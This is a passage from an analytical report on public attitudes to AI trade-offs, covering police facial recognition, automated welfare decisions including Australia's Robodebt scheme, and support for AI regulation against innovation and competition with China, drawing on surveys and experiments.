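Live scanning was also more widely accepted in areas with a lot of crime, where 79% thought it always or usually acceptable, compared with 36% in areas with little. Even among the 306 people who had said that police should never scan crowds for suspects, 54% accepted it for murder cases, and only 30% still rejected it for every crime on the list.

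Americans make similar distinctions. Kugler found that 78% were comfortable with police searching driving licence photos for a murder suspect, 72% for a car thief and 63% for a witness to a murder. Most were uncomfortable with using the technology to fine jaywalkers. Fewer than 40% accepted a city identifying the audience at a free show in a park to send them donation requests, a fairly harmless purpose.

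The number of innocent people the cameras scan seems to matter much less. When police wanted to find the car thief by searching live video from every public camera in the city, 69% were still comfortable, only 3 points fewer than for identifying him from a single photo. A Harris Poll for a company that sells surveillance technology, covered in KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring*, found support for the first kind of surveillance and opposition to the second. A city-wide search for one thief is both targeted and indiscriminate, because it has to check everybody's face to find him, and people seem to judge it by its target.

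### Accuracy

People who think facial recognition is accurate are much more comfortable with police using it. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned a survey of 3,216 adults in February 2025. Among those who thought the technology accurate, 83% were comfortable with police use, compared with 30% of those who thought it inaccurate.

An experiment suggests that accuracy causes only part of this gap. Kugler had 608 Americans read one of three short texts about facial recognition. One described how much the software had improved, and the other two described its errors, including its higher error rates for women and ethnic minorities. Only 3% of the first group rated it "not very effective", compared with about a quarter of the others. People who had read about errors were only modestly less comfortable with facial recognition, and a majority still accepted most of the five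 uses they rated. The texts changed only some people's opinion of the software, which would have diluted the effect. But it is also likely that people who approve of facial recognition for other reasons assume that it works.

Readers may also not realise that even a small error rate can make a large share of alerts wrong when the software scans a crowd. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on a watchlist. The software spots 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everybody else. Police get 18 correct alerts and about 10 wrong ones, so more than a third of the people they approach are not on the list.

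Those mistakes may affect some groups more often than others. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 28% of Black Americans thought that widespread police use would definitely lead to more false arrests, compared with 11% of White Americans. Ethnicity predicts overall acceptance less consistently. Kugler found no clear differences by race, while the Home Office found White people more supportive and Black people more opposed. In the ICO survey, 70% of Black men were comfortable with police use but only 40% of Black women, though these groups were small.

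### Who runs the cameras

People accept the same face scan more readily from some operators than from others. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed people in four countries in 2019. The table covers the 6,099 respondents who had heard of facial recognition.

| | China | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
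| See more benefits than risks | 68% | 54% | 51% | 53% |
| Accept it from central government | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Accept it from a private company | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Accept it from a public–private partnership | 53% | 51% | 48% | 58% |

Germans were about as likely as Britons and Americans to see more benefits than risks in the technology, but considerably less likely to accept it. Some Germans who saw more benefits than risks evidently still did not accept it.

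Acceptance was lowest for private companies in all four countries, but partnerships that include a company were well accepted. Respondents may have hoped that each partner would monitor the other. They may also not have known that private companies supply almost every government system, as Kostka and colleagues point out. The survey recruited participants through phone apps and mobile websites, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than average. Some participants in China may also have been cautious in their answers about state surveillance.

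More recent polls also find that support for biometric technology varies with who uses it. Morning Consult (2025) reports that most American voters approve of police, airport security and banks using facial recognition, while 37% approve of social media companies using it. In Britain, an Alan Turing Institute survey found support for police use of biometrics and scepticism about its use by private organisations, according to Biometric Update's *Brits support police use of biometrics technology but only if its regulated*.

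Support for police use of facial recognition also rises with trust in the police. According to the Home Office, 81% of people who completely trust the police support it, compared with 72% of those who trust them somewhat, 46% of those who do not trust them very much and 30% of those who do not trust them at all. People like facial recognition least when an officer runs the check on a phone, and members of the ICO's focus groups who disliked this use talked about "bad apples" in the police rather than about the software.

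British surveys are not precise enough to show whether falling trust in the police has reduced support for facial recognition. The University of Reading found that the share of people who trust the police to use the technology responsibly fell from 63% in 2020 to about 55% in 2026, while support for using it in criminal investigations barely moved, from 90% to 89%. Policing Insight gives the 2026 sample as 1,001 people in England and Wales, whereas the earlier one covered the whole United Kingdom. Support is 26 points higher among people who trust the police somewhat than among those who do not trust them very much. If trust causes that gap, an 8-point fall in trust would lower support by only about 2 points (0.08 × 26), which is too small a change for these surveys to detect.

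### Whether people are trading privacy for security

Politicians and researchers often describe such surveillance as a trade of privacy for security, and some of the evidence fits. People accept more scanning where there is more crime, and more for murder than for minor offences. In the ICO survey, 70% thought police should tell the public where they use live scanning, but 61% put effectiveness ahead of openness when told that suspects could then stay away. One member of a focus group said, "If you let people know, then they'll just avoid the area". *Facial Recognition Technology in Policing* (2025), a survey of American adults, found that beliefs about both safety and privacy influence support.

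Critics object that the phrase takes the gain in security for granted. The ICO figures give them some support.

| Belief about police facial recognition | Comfortable with it, among those who agree | Comfortable with it, among those who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Society benefits from it | 82% | 11% |
| It infringes civil liberties and privacy | 56% | 80% |

More than half of those who saw an intrusion were comfortable anyway, as expected if people trade privacy for a benefit, but hardly anyone who denied the benefit was comfortable. Belief in the benefit divides people by 71 points and belief in the intrusion by 24, which suggests that people disagree more sharply over whether they get anything in return than over what they give up.

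But doubt about the benefit can't explain most of the discomfort. Only 9% of respondents denied that society benefits, while 18% were uncomfortable, so at least half of the uncomfortable respondents did not deny the benefit. Saying that society benefits from something is also close to expressing approval of it, which probably exaggerates the 71-point gap.

People also see the benefit as mostly for society rather than for themselves. In the Home Office survey, 75% said facial recognition makes it easier to catch criminals, but only 23% said it makes them feel safer. One possible reason is that people cannot tell when they have been spared a robbery, just as they cannot tell when a self-driving car has spared them a crash. Alternatively, many people may already feel safe enough, in which case they are being asked to give up some privacy mainly for the sake of others.

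A second criticism is that people object to who holds the data rather than to being seen. In the Home Office survey, the most common worry was that somebody could misuse or hack the technology (68%), compared with 46% who worried about the lack of control over what the police collect. A thief or stalker with access to a police database would threaten people's safety as well as their privacy, so collecting the data could also make people less safe. The low acceptance of private operators also supports the criticism, although another reason for it may be that people expect a company's cameras to prevent less crime.

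People don't necessarily judge the security benefits and privacy harms of surveillance separately. Kostka and colleagues cite research in six European countries in which people who trusted political institutions tended to see surveillance as improving their security, while those suspicious of the government's intentions mainly saw an invasion of privacy. A person's overall feeling about the operator could produce both judgements, much as the affect heuristic shapes judgements of risk and benefit.

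If much of people's concern is about the operator, legal limits should help even when the cameras record as much as before. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of British people would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% in 2023. The question was about AI in general. For facial recognition, the British government finished consulting on a new legal framework in February 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

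Many people may not have weighed the trade-off at all. Boudreaux, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, found that many Americans had no strong opinion about government use of facial recognition. About a quarter of the Home Office's respondents neither supported nor opposed police use of it. DCU's *Balancing privacy and trust* argues that people in public places rarely weigh the trade-off consciously, because they may not know that a sensor is there or what it records.

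An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, designed a Chinese experiment to find out what happens when people do have to choose. They planned to recruit 2,000 people and ask them to rate the importance of smooth traffic, road safety and the privacy of personal data from 1 to 9. In a conjoint task, 1,800 of them would then choose twice between AI traffic management systems that differ in how much they speed up traffic, how safe they make the roads and what data they collect. The other 200 would read a neutral description instead. Everybody would then rate the three aims again.

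An and Zhu registered the study in March 2026, with an end date of 31 December, and have not published results. If people rate privacy lower after making the choices, surveys about privacy alone may overstate how much privacy people would insist on keeping. If they rate it higher, some of the support for surveillance may come from people who have not yet thought about what they would give up for it.

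## Welfare decisions: faster answers against wrongful refusals

Anyone who walks through a city may pass a police camera, but most people never wait for a decision on a welfare claim. They can still vote for a government that promises faster decisions, or tell a pollster that a few more mistakes would be acceptable, so, as with data centres, many of those who judge the trade-off between speed and mistakes are not affected by the result.

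A family without savings may badly need a quick answer, and AI can check claims faster than staff can. But these systems often look mainly for fraud, so they can refuse people who are entitled to help. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey of the British public, 52% thought AI would make decisions on benefit claims faster and easier, while 60% worried that staff would rely on it too much. 47% saw this use as beneficial, and the share concerned about it rose from 44% to 59% in two years.

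Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, measured how many extra wrongful refusals people would accept in return for a faster decision. They ran three studies with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain.

### How much error a week is worth

In February 2022, the researchers asked 987 Americans whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to decide a welfare claim. The public servant would take eight weeks. The AI program would decide one to six weeks sooner but make 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals. Participants rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered from their own position. The others answered from the opposite one, so people who did not claim benefits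 imagined applying for them.

Among the 506 who answered for themselves, ratings rose with each week saved and fell with each increase in errors. Dividing the first effect by the second gives an exchange rate, and one week was worth 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals. These Americans would therefore like an AI program about equally well if it became three weeks faster and its error rate rose by 7.2 points:

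3 weeks × 2.4 percentage points = 7.2 percentage points

If 1,000 eligible people applied, the change would save them a total of 3,000 weeks of waiting, but the program would wrongly refuse about 72 more of them, or about one for every 42 weeks saved.

In the British study, 1,462 participants were asked in September 2022 about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. A public servant would take four weeks to decide a claim, while the AI program could be up to three weeks faster but make up to 20% more wrongful refusals. For participants, saving one week made up for an increase of 5 percentage points in wrongful refusals, about twice the increase in the United States study.

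This doesn't necessarily mean that Britons tolerate more errors, because people may have been judging the time saved as a share of the whole wait. A week is an eighth of an eight-week wait but a quarter of a four-week one. For each 1% cut in the wait, both groups accepted about 0.2 percentage points more wrongful refusals (2.4 ÷ 12.5 and 5 ÷ 25), though the countries and the benefits also differed.

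For the same reason, neither rate should be extended beyond the values people saw. At the American rate, people would accept about 19 points more wrongful refusals in exchange for an instant decision, but nobody rated one. The last week of a wait may matter far more than the first to somebody about to miss the rent. People may also reject any time saving once errors pass a certain level, which a single average rate would not show.

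The description of errors was also ambiguous. If public servants wrongly refuse 10 claims in 100, "5% more" could mean 15 wrongful refusals or 10.5. Dong and colleagues treat the figure as percentage points, but some participants may have pictured the smaller increase. All the participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid surveys, and probably had more experience of technology than most people who claim benefits.

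### Equal performance and the right to appeal

People may accept more errors in return for a faster decision and still prefer, on average, that a public servant make it. In the British study, a program as fast and as accurate as a public servant received an average rating of 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. If the effects of speed and errors simply add up, a program that was one week faster but had an error rate 5 points higher would also score about 45.

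An earlier Australian survey, *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, found a stronger preference. Asked to weigh speed, convenience and accuracy against human contact and discretion, 52% of respondents leaned towards the human qualities and 20% towards the machine's. The question combined several qualities, so the result can't show which of them people cared about.

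Dong and colleagues also told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed it, but their ratings of the AI programs did not differ significantly from those of participants who weren't told. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, however, 65% of people said that a way to appeal against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. Both results can hold, because people can want a right of appeal and still prefer a human to make the original decision. A claimant who wins an appeal after two months has also gone without the money for that time. The experiment is better evidence of how a right of appeal would change people's views, since survey respondents choosing from a list of safeguards have little reason to leave one out.

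Participants in the British study also said how each program would affect their trust in the government. The programs they liked least were generally those they said would reduce their trust the most, and errors mattered more to trust than delays did. But they answered both questions about each program together, so they may have been trying to keep their answers consistent.

### Claimants and everyone else

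Claimants rated the AI programs 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did on a 100-point scale in the American study, and 5.7 points lower in the British one. These gaps are small compared with the disagreement within each group. Based on the spread of the British ratings, a randomly chosen non-claimant would rate the programs higher than a randomly chosen claimant only about 56% of the time.

The wording is probably not the main cause of the gap, though it could have produced some of it. Claimants rated programs that would handle their own application, while non-claimants considered a stranger's. But American non-claimants who imagined applying themselves gave almost the same ratings as those who considered a stranger's application.

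Income is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that people on low incomes were more likely than others to think their concerns about AI outweighed its benefits, even after adjusting for age, education and digital skills. Claimants' views may therefore partly reflect a more general wariness among poorer people. The comparison may also understate the effect of having been harmed, because claimants in the British study were people already receiving Universal Credit, and anyone wrongly refused it counted as a non-claimant.

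The participants who took the opposite position show how well each group understood the other.

| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' actual ratings, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' estimate of claimants' ratings | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' estimate of non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low |

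American non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings by about as much as the two groups actually differed, so in effect they assumed that claimants felt the way they did. Psychologists call this false consensus, and an earlier version of the paper was called *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*. American claimants made much the same mistake, underestimating non-claimants' ratings.

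In Britain, the researchers paid participants 3p for every estimate within five points of the other group's average, up to 60p on top of a £1.60 fee. Non-claimants still guessed too high, while the claimants' small error could have been due to chance. Non-claimants who knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits or expected to claim soon did not clearly guess better than other non-claimants.

Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants' views of welfare AI better than non-claimants understand theirs. The British results support this well, but the American results are weaker evidence because the two groups' errors were similar in size and only about a hundred claimants made estimates.

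### Choosing between two AI programs

A study in December 2024 suggests that greater fear of mistakes does not explain claimants' lower ratings. In this conjoint experiment, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, each chose 30 times between two AI programs and could not choose a human instead.

This time participants learned that public servants took 40 working days to answer a claim and wrongly refused 30% of claims. The programs could cut the wait by up to half and raise the chance of a wrongful refusal by up to half. Participants were also told what each percentage meant, for example that "10% higher" meant 33% instead of 30%. The table shows, in percentage points, how some of these changes affected a program's chance of being chosen.

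| Change in the program | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 10% shorter | +1 | +6 |
| Wait 50% shorter | +11 | +19 |
| Wrongful refusals 10% more likely | −12 | −11 |
| Wrongful refusals 50% more likely | −58 | −64 |

Claimants cared nearly as much as non-claimants about errors, but only about half as much about speed. Careless answering is unlikely to explain this difference, because it should have weakened both effects by a similar amount.

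Claimants care less about speed than non-claimants do, which is odd because claimants are the ones who wait for decisions. This may be because most of the claimants already received their benefits and were not waiting. They may also know from experience that a quick decision is of little use if it is wrong. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may put more weight on something else that non-claimants fail to recognise. Whatever the reason, claimants' lower ratings in the 2022 studies may have reflected an objection to replacing a person with AI, which nobody could express when both options were AI.

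Both groups were also much stricter about errors than the Americans in the 2022 study. For each 1% cut in the wait, they accepted about a 0.2% relative increase in the chance of a wrongful refusal. For a 40-day wait cut by a working week, or 12.5%, they would therefore accept an increase of about 2.5%. On a base of 30%, that is 0.75 percentage points, compared with 2.4 in 2022. Participants may have been less willing to accept more wrongful refusals because they knew how many people were already wrongly refused, although choosing between two programs is also a different task from rating one.

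The groups' estimates of each other were less lopsided here. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and errors, while claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about errors.

### Whose opinion the average describes

About a fifth of the 2022 American sample claimed benefits, roughly as expected for a sample meant to resemble the population. Claimants' average rating was 5.9 points below non-claimants', so the overall average was about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' rating (0.2 × 5.9) and 4.7 points above the claimants'. The overall average therefore mostly reflected the views of people who would face neither the delays nor the wrongful refusals. Surveying more people would make it more precise, but no closer to claimants' views.

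If the gap between claimants and non-claimants were larger, most voters could support a system that most claimants oppose. For example, if 80 of 100 voters do not claim benefits and 60% of them approve of an automated system, while only 30% of the 20 claimants do, then 54 voters approve (48 + 6). A minister could truthfully announce majority support for a system that 70% of claimants reject.

Pollsters would have to survey enough claimants to report their answers separately, because non-claimants guess wrong when asked to put themselves in a claimant's place, even if they are paid to guess well. The Ada Lovelace Institute did something similar for other groups that surveys often miss, and found that 71% of Black people in Britain were concerned about AI deciding who is eligible for benefits, compared with 59% of the public.

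Taxpayers can reasonably claim a stake too, because they pay for the benefits and for the staff who process claims. But participants in these studies weighed one harm to claimants against another. They were not told that AI would save public money or catch more fraud, so non-claimants' answers are weak evidence of what they would want as taxpayers.

Taxpayers' interests are clearer when easier access to benefits also lets in ineligible people. The researchers Sebastian Jilke and Elizabeth Bell asked 2,250 Americans how many ineligible recipients they would accept if lighter paperwork brought benefits to 1,000 more eligible people. They report an average answer of 192 in *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?*, a post on Don Moynihan's newsletter.

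Answers also varied widely around this average. Republicans would accept about 3 ineligible recipients when asked about "welfare", but 107 when asked about unemployment insurance. Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility* (2026) reports that 1,021 participants would vote to keep the existing paperwork and 941 to reduce it. A generous minority may therefore have raised the average.

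People with different stakes sometimes agree. *The Marginal Disutility from Corruption in Social Programs* (Gaduh, Hanna and Olken, 2023) found that in Indonesia, the officials who run aid programmes and the people who receive the aid judged losses to corruption and fraud similarly. Perhaps they agreed because money stolen from an aid programme is lost to both.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that taxpayers can end up paying for automated errors too. It was much simpler than modern AI, and it demanded money back from people instead of refusing their claims. The government compared the income people reported with tax records, and averaged their income over the year to decide whether it had overpaid them. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while out of work.

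Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept issuing debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023).

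Automation also sped up the processing of benefit claims in Australia. Dong and colleagues cite the welfare agency's 2019–20 annual report, in which the agency said it had processed 1.3 million unemployment benefit claims in 55 days, a volume that normally took two and a half years.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review and a plain explanation of how the process works. The British experiment suggests that these measures may not make such systems more popular, but they would have given people with false debts a better chance of clearing them. By June 2026 the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is over three times the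 amount it had wrongly recovered, though the total may include refunds.

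## Safety against growth and national advantage in AI policy

Rules on how fast companies may develop AI affect everybody, unlike a wrong decision on a welfare claim, which harms one family. Strict rules might prevent disasters, but they might also reduce a country's jobs and income or help a rival overtake it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Support for regulation is therefore hard to interpret unless people have considered what they might lose by it.

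### Polls that mention no cost

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly when pollsters don't mention a downside to slowing down. In a September poll of 2,140 adults from a probability panel, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities in both parties said it was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

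In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same share, 63%. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. More people in the September poll thought the pace was about right (27% against Pew's 19%) or too slow (8% against 2%), so people without a firm view probably don't lean towards "too fast".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI to slow down but not to stop. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. More than a third must have supported both. These respondents may have wanted a pause now and slow development later, or may have agreed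 with any proposal that sounded cautious.

Europeans also favour regulation. In 2025 YouGov asked people in seven EU countries whether effective regulation or encouraging AI development mattered more, and 55% to 73% chose regulation, depending on the country. Respondents had to rank the two aims, but the question still didn't specify what they would give up for regulation.

The conference paper *Preferences over AI Regulation* proposes that support for regulation depends on arguments about AI's risks, the drawbacks of regulating it and alternatives to government. A survey question about the pace of AI development brings the risks to mind but leaves out the other two.

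The September poll also shows what people might mind giving up for safety. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also said this about growing the economy, but only about half did about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Pollsters who ask people to trade some innovation for safety are therefore asking many of them to give up something they don't value very highly.

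### Safety or innovation in seven countries

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each. Three pairs were about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied in three ways.

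| Feature of the proposal | More popular version | Less popular version | Gap in how often people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI | 12 points |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms | About 3 points |
| Where the rules apply | Internationally | Nationally | About 3 points |

The 12-point gap understates how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Across all pairs, safety proposals won 56% of the time, or 6 points more than half. If that whole advantage came from the other 57% of pairs, then in those pairs it was:

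6 ÷ 0.57 = about 10.5 points

Given a choice between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal, people therefore chose safety about 60% of the time. This is a clear preference, but much less lopsided than the answers to questions about pace.

Some of the choices were probably careless. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and respondents chose the proposal that came first 56% of the time. The order was random, so this tendency doesn't bias the result for safety. The preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

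The preference for safety was about as strong for warfare as for the workplace and policing, even though respondents had just read that military AI could bring an advantage on the battlefield. The preference varied more between countries than between these areas. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China. In China it was not statistically significant.

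Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in India and China may care more about growth because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of economic development. Development can't be the whole reason, since Brazil and South Africa are in the same World Bank income group as China. People in different countries may also expect different things from AI. Across the whole sample, respondents who saw AI as a risk, or who expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly.

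The effect of a safety purpose was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these advantages. This fits the explanation based on unequal shares, because privileged people may expect to gain more from innovation. But the Indian and Chinese samples contained unusually many well-educated people with high incomes, so part of the gap may come from differences between countries. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

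The experiment also didn't tell respondents how much innovation would be lost if they chose the safety proposal over the one promoting innovation, or how that loss would affect their wages. The researchers tried to make the choice fair by first describing benefits such as productivity and economic growth, but the safety proposal mentioned "people" and "harms", while the innovation proposal mentioned only technology. A proposal to raise people's incomes might have won more support than the innovation proposal did.

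For the same reason, the results can show that people rank safety above innovation, but not how much innovation they would give up for a given gain in safety. The welfare studies could measure that kind of trade-off between waiting times and wrongful refusals.

### Jobs against privacy and fairness

An earlier experiment described the economic stakes more concretely. In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) showed each of 932 people in Germany, Britain, Chile, China and India five pairs of algorithms and asked which one in each pair to prohibit. The algorithms varied in seven ways, including whether they put people like the respondent at risk of unemployment, created new jobs, collected data without consent or discriminated.

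The table shows how much, in percentage points, each feature changed an algorithm's chance of being the one people banned. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Germany | Britain | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Takes data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
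| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

(The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk.)

The two economic effects roughly cancel out. In Germany, for instance, an algorithm that both threatened and created jobs was only about 2 points more likely to face a ban than one that did neither (15 − 13). In China it was about 6 points less likely. This is surprising because the unemployment would affect people like the respondent, while the new jobs would benefit society as a whole. Respondents may have hoped to get a new job themselves, or cared about the country as well as themselves.

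Ethical faults mattered too, especially in Germany and Britain. Ehret combined the effects to predict how people would treat an algorithm that had ethical faults but created jobs and put few at risk. He found no sign that people in any of the five countries would ban it less often than the average algorithm, and he predicted that Germans would ban it more often. He concluded that ethical faults vastly outweigh economic benefits.

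That comparison was not quite even, because it set four faults against only two economic benefits. The unethical algorithm took data without consent, discriminated, made choices between humans and money, and was impossible to understand. The effects are closer in size when each fault is considered separately. In Britain, taking data without consent raised the chance of a ban by 14 points, and creating jobs lowered it by the same amount.

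In the experiment, banning an algorithm also meant giving up any jobs it would create. But participants had to ban one algorithm from each pair even if they would have allowed both, so the results don't show how many people want bans at all.

The differences between countries are also uncertain, because each country had fewer than 200 participants on average. All the participants came from opt-in panels, and those from India were mostly urban, educated men. Ehret collected the data in 2019, when few people had knowingly used an AI tool.

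Together, the two experiments suggest that people's choices depend on how the economic benefit is described. Safety outweighed "innovation" in the later experiment, while new jobs could make up for a serious fault in the earlier one. People may not connect innovation with jobs, or may even expect AI innovation to destroy jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. For someone like him, slower innovation could be a benefit of regulation.

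### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

Two American polls from 2026 seem to disagree about whether people would risk their country's position in AI for the sake of safety.

The first comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. In its *AI Governance*, 83% of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) until its risks are better understood. The question's wording included no drawback to slowing down.

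Fathom then added drawbacks to some of its questions. Of those asked, 86% still said it was important to check AI systems against standards "even if it slows innovation", and 87% said it was important to hold companies accountable "even if this creates liability risks for companies". These are weak tests, because people can call safety checks important without ranking them above anything else. Company liability may also seem a minor drawback to people who don't own a company.

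In the survey covered by Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 47% of respondents supported international cooperation on AI, but only 34% did if the United States had to cede control.

In the second poll, by the polling company Change Research, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if this might mean giving up the American lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

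| | Fathom | Change Research |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 29 January–4 February 2026 | 3–7 April 2026 |
| Participants | 2,036 people, surveyed online | 2,702 registered voters |
| Policy | International cooperation on AI | Stricter rules for AI |
| Cost | The US cedes control | The US may lose its lead to China |
| Result | Support falls from 47% to 34% | A majority still chooses the policy |

The polls covered different policies, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Fathom's 83% supported slowing AI down, but the question didn't specify who would do it. Only about half supported international coordination even without the condition of giving up control, which lowered support another 13 points, to 34%. Most of the fall from 83% to 34% therefore came from changing the policy rather than adding the condition, although some people may have assumed that any international agreement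 would limit American control. Change Research asked about rules, which Americans could make for themselves.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment supports the same conclusion. American respondents clearly preferred safety to innovation but had no clear preference between international and national rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules. People in both countries may want AI to be safe without wanting other countries to help decide how.

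The loss was also certain in Fathom's question, which made loss of control a condition of cooperation, but only possible in Change Research's. Many Americans may also think that China already leads. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), Americans were three times as likely to say that China was more advanced in AI as to say that the United States was, though many were unsure. Someone who thinks the United States has already lost the lead risks little by accepting stricter rules. In the same survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important.

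The format of the questions also matters. When Fathom made people choose between international coordination on artificial general intelligence and full American control over AI, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. Republicans were the only group to prefer control. The 49% is well above the 34% who supported cooperation when it meant giving up control. People who don't support a policy may still prefer it to the alternative, which could also affect Change Research's results because it too made people choose between two options.

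The samples probably differ less than the questions, but they may also affect the results. Among Fathom's participants, 40% said they were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% were both, whereas most national surveys find more concern than excitement. This enthusiasm makes it more striking that 83% of them wanted to slow the most advanced AI, though it may also have made them more anxious to keep control of the technology.

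Fathom wants independent experts to have a formal role in overseeing AI, so it has an interest in some of its results. But the fall in support for international cooperation doesn't obviously help its case. Change Research doesn't name an outside client for its poll.

Voters also care about competition with China. In a Change Research survey from March 2025, a majority wanted to keep the American lead and to slow China's progress. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if they made American companies less competitive. A politician could truthfully cite these results for or against regulation. The two preferences are compatible as long as the United States can adopt stricter rules and still keep its lead.

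Some people also reject the argument that competition with China makes regulation unwise. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she didn't understand why the United States couldn't be "more humane about it" just because China was developing AI too.

### Whether visible benefits would reduce demands for regulation

The best direct evidence is against the idea that people want AI regulated because they haven't noticed its benefits, and would want less regulation if they did. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021 about AI in general and six uses, including medical diagnosis, policing and weapons. People who expected more benefit from AI, for themselves or for society, were more supportive of using it, but perceived benefit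 did not explain their support for governing it.

People can reasonably want both to use a technology and to have rules for it. Someone who drives every day still wants the government to require working brakes, and may care more about them than someone who never drives. Stewart regularly uses AI to prepare her pupils' assignments, and she is frustrated that the government won't regulate it.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI, most of whom had worked in technology or science. The students were more supportive than the public of using AI, but not more supportive of regulating it.

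The researchers assumed in their statistical model that perceived benefit affects support for AI and not the reverse. This is a problem for the link between benefit and use, because people who already support AI may look for benefits to justify their support. It is less of a problem for governance, where the researchers found no such link. However, two opposite effects could have cancelled out. Some people who see large benefits may think rules are unnecessary, while others may want rules so that AI can spread without a disaster. The participants came from an opt-in panel, and few of them could have talked with a capable chatbot in 2021.

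More recent evidence is mixed. In the 2023 British experiment, using ChatGPT for half an hour made people somewhat less likely to want the government to limit some uses of AI. Fathom found that the heaviest users of AI were the most willing to accept less governance in exchange for speed. They were also younger than other participants, more often male and slightly more often Republican, so their use of AI may not be the reason.

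In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who knew more about AI or saw it as riskier were more supportive of regulation. Trust in technology firms made no clear difference, which fits poorly with the explanation based on distrust. A company that wants less regulation might therefore have to persuade people that AI is safe, not only that it is useful or that the company means well. Benefits could help indirectly by making AI seem less risky, but this effect was small in the experiments on the affect heuristic.

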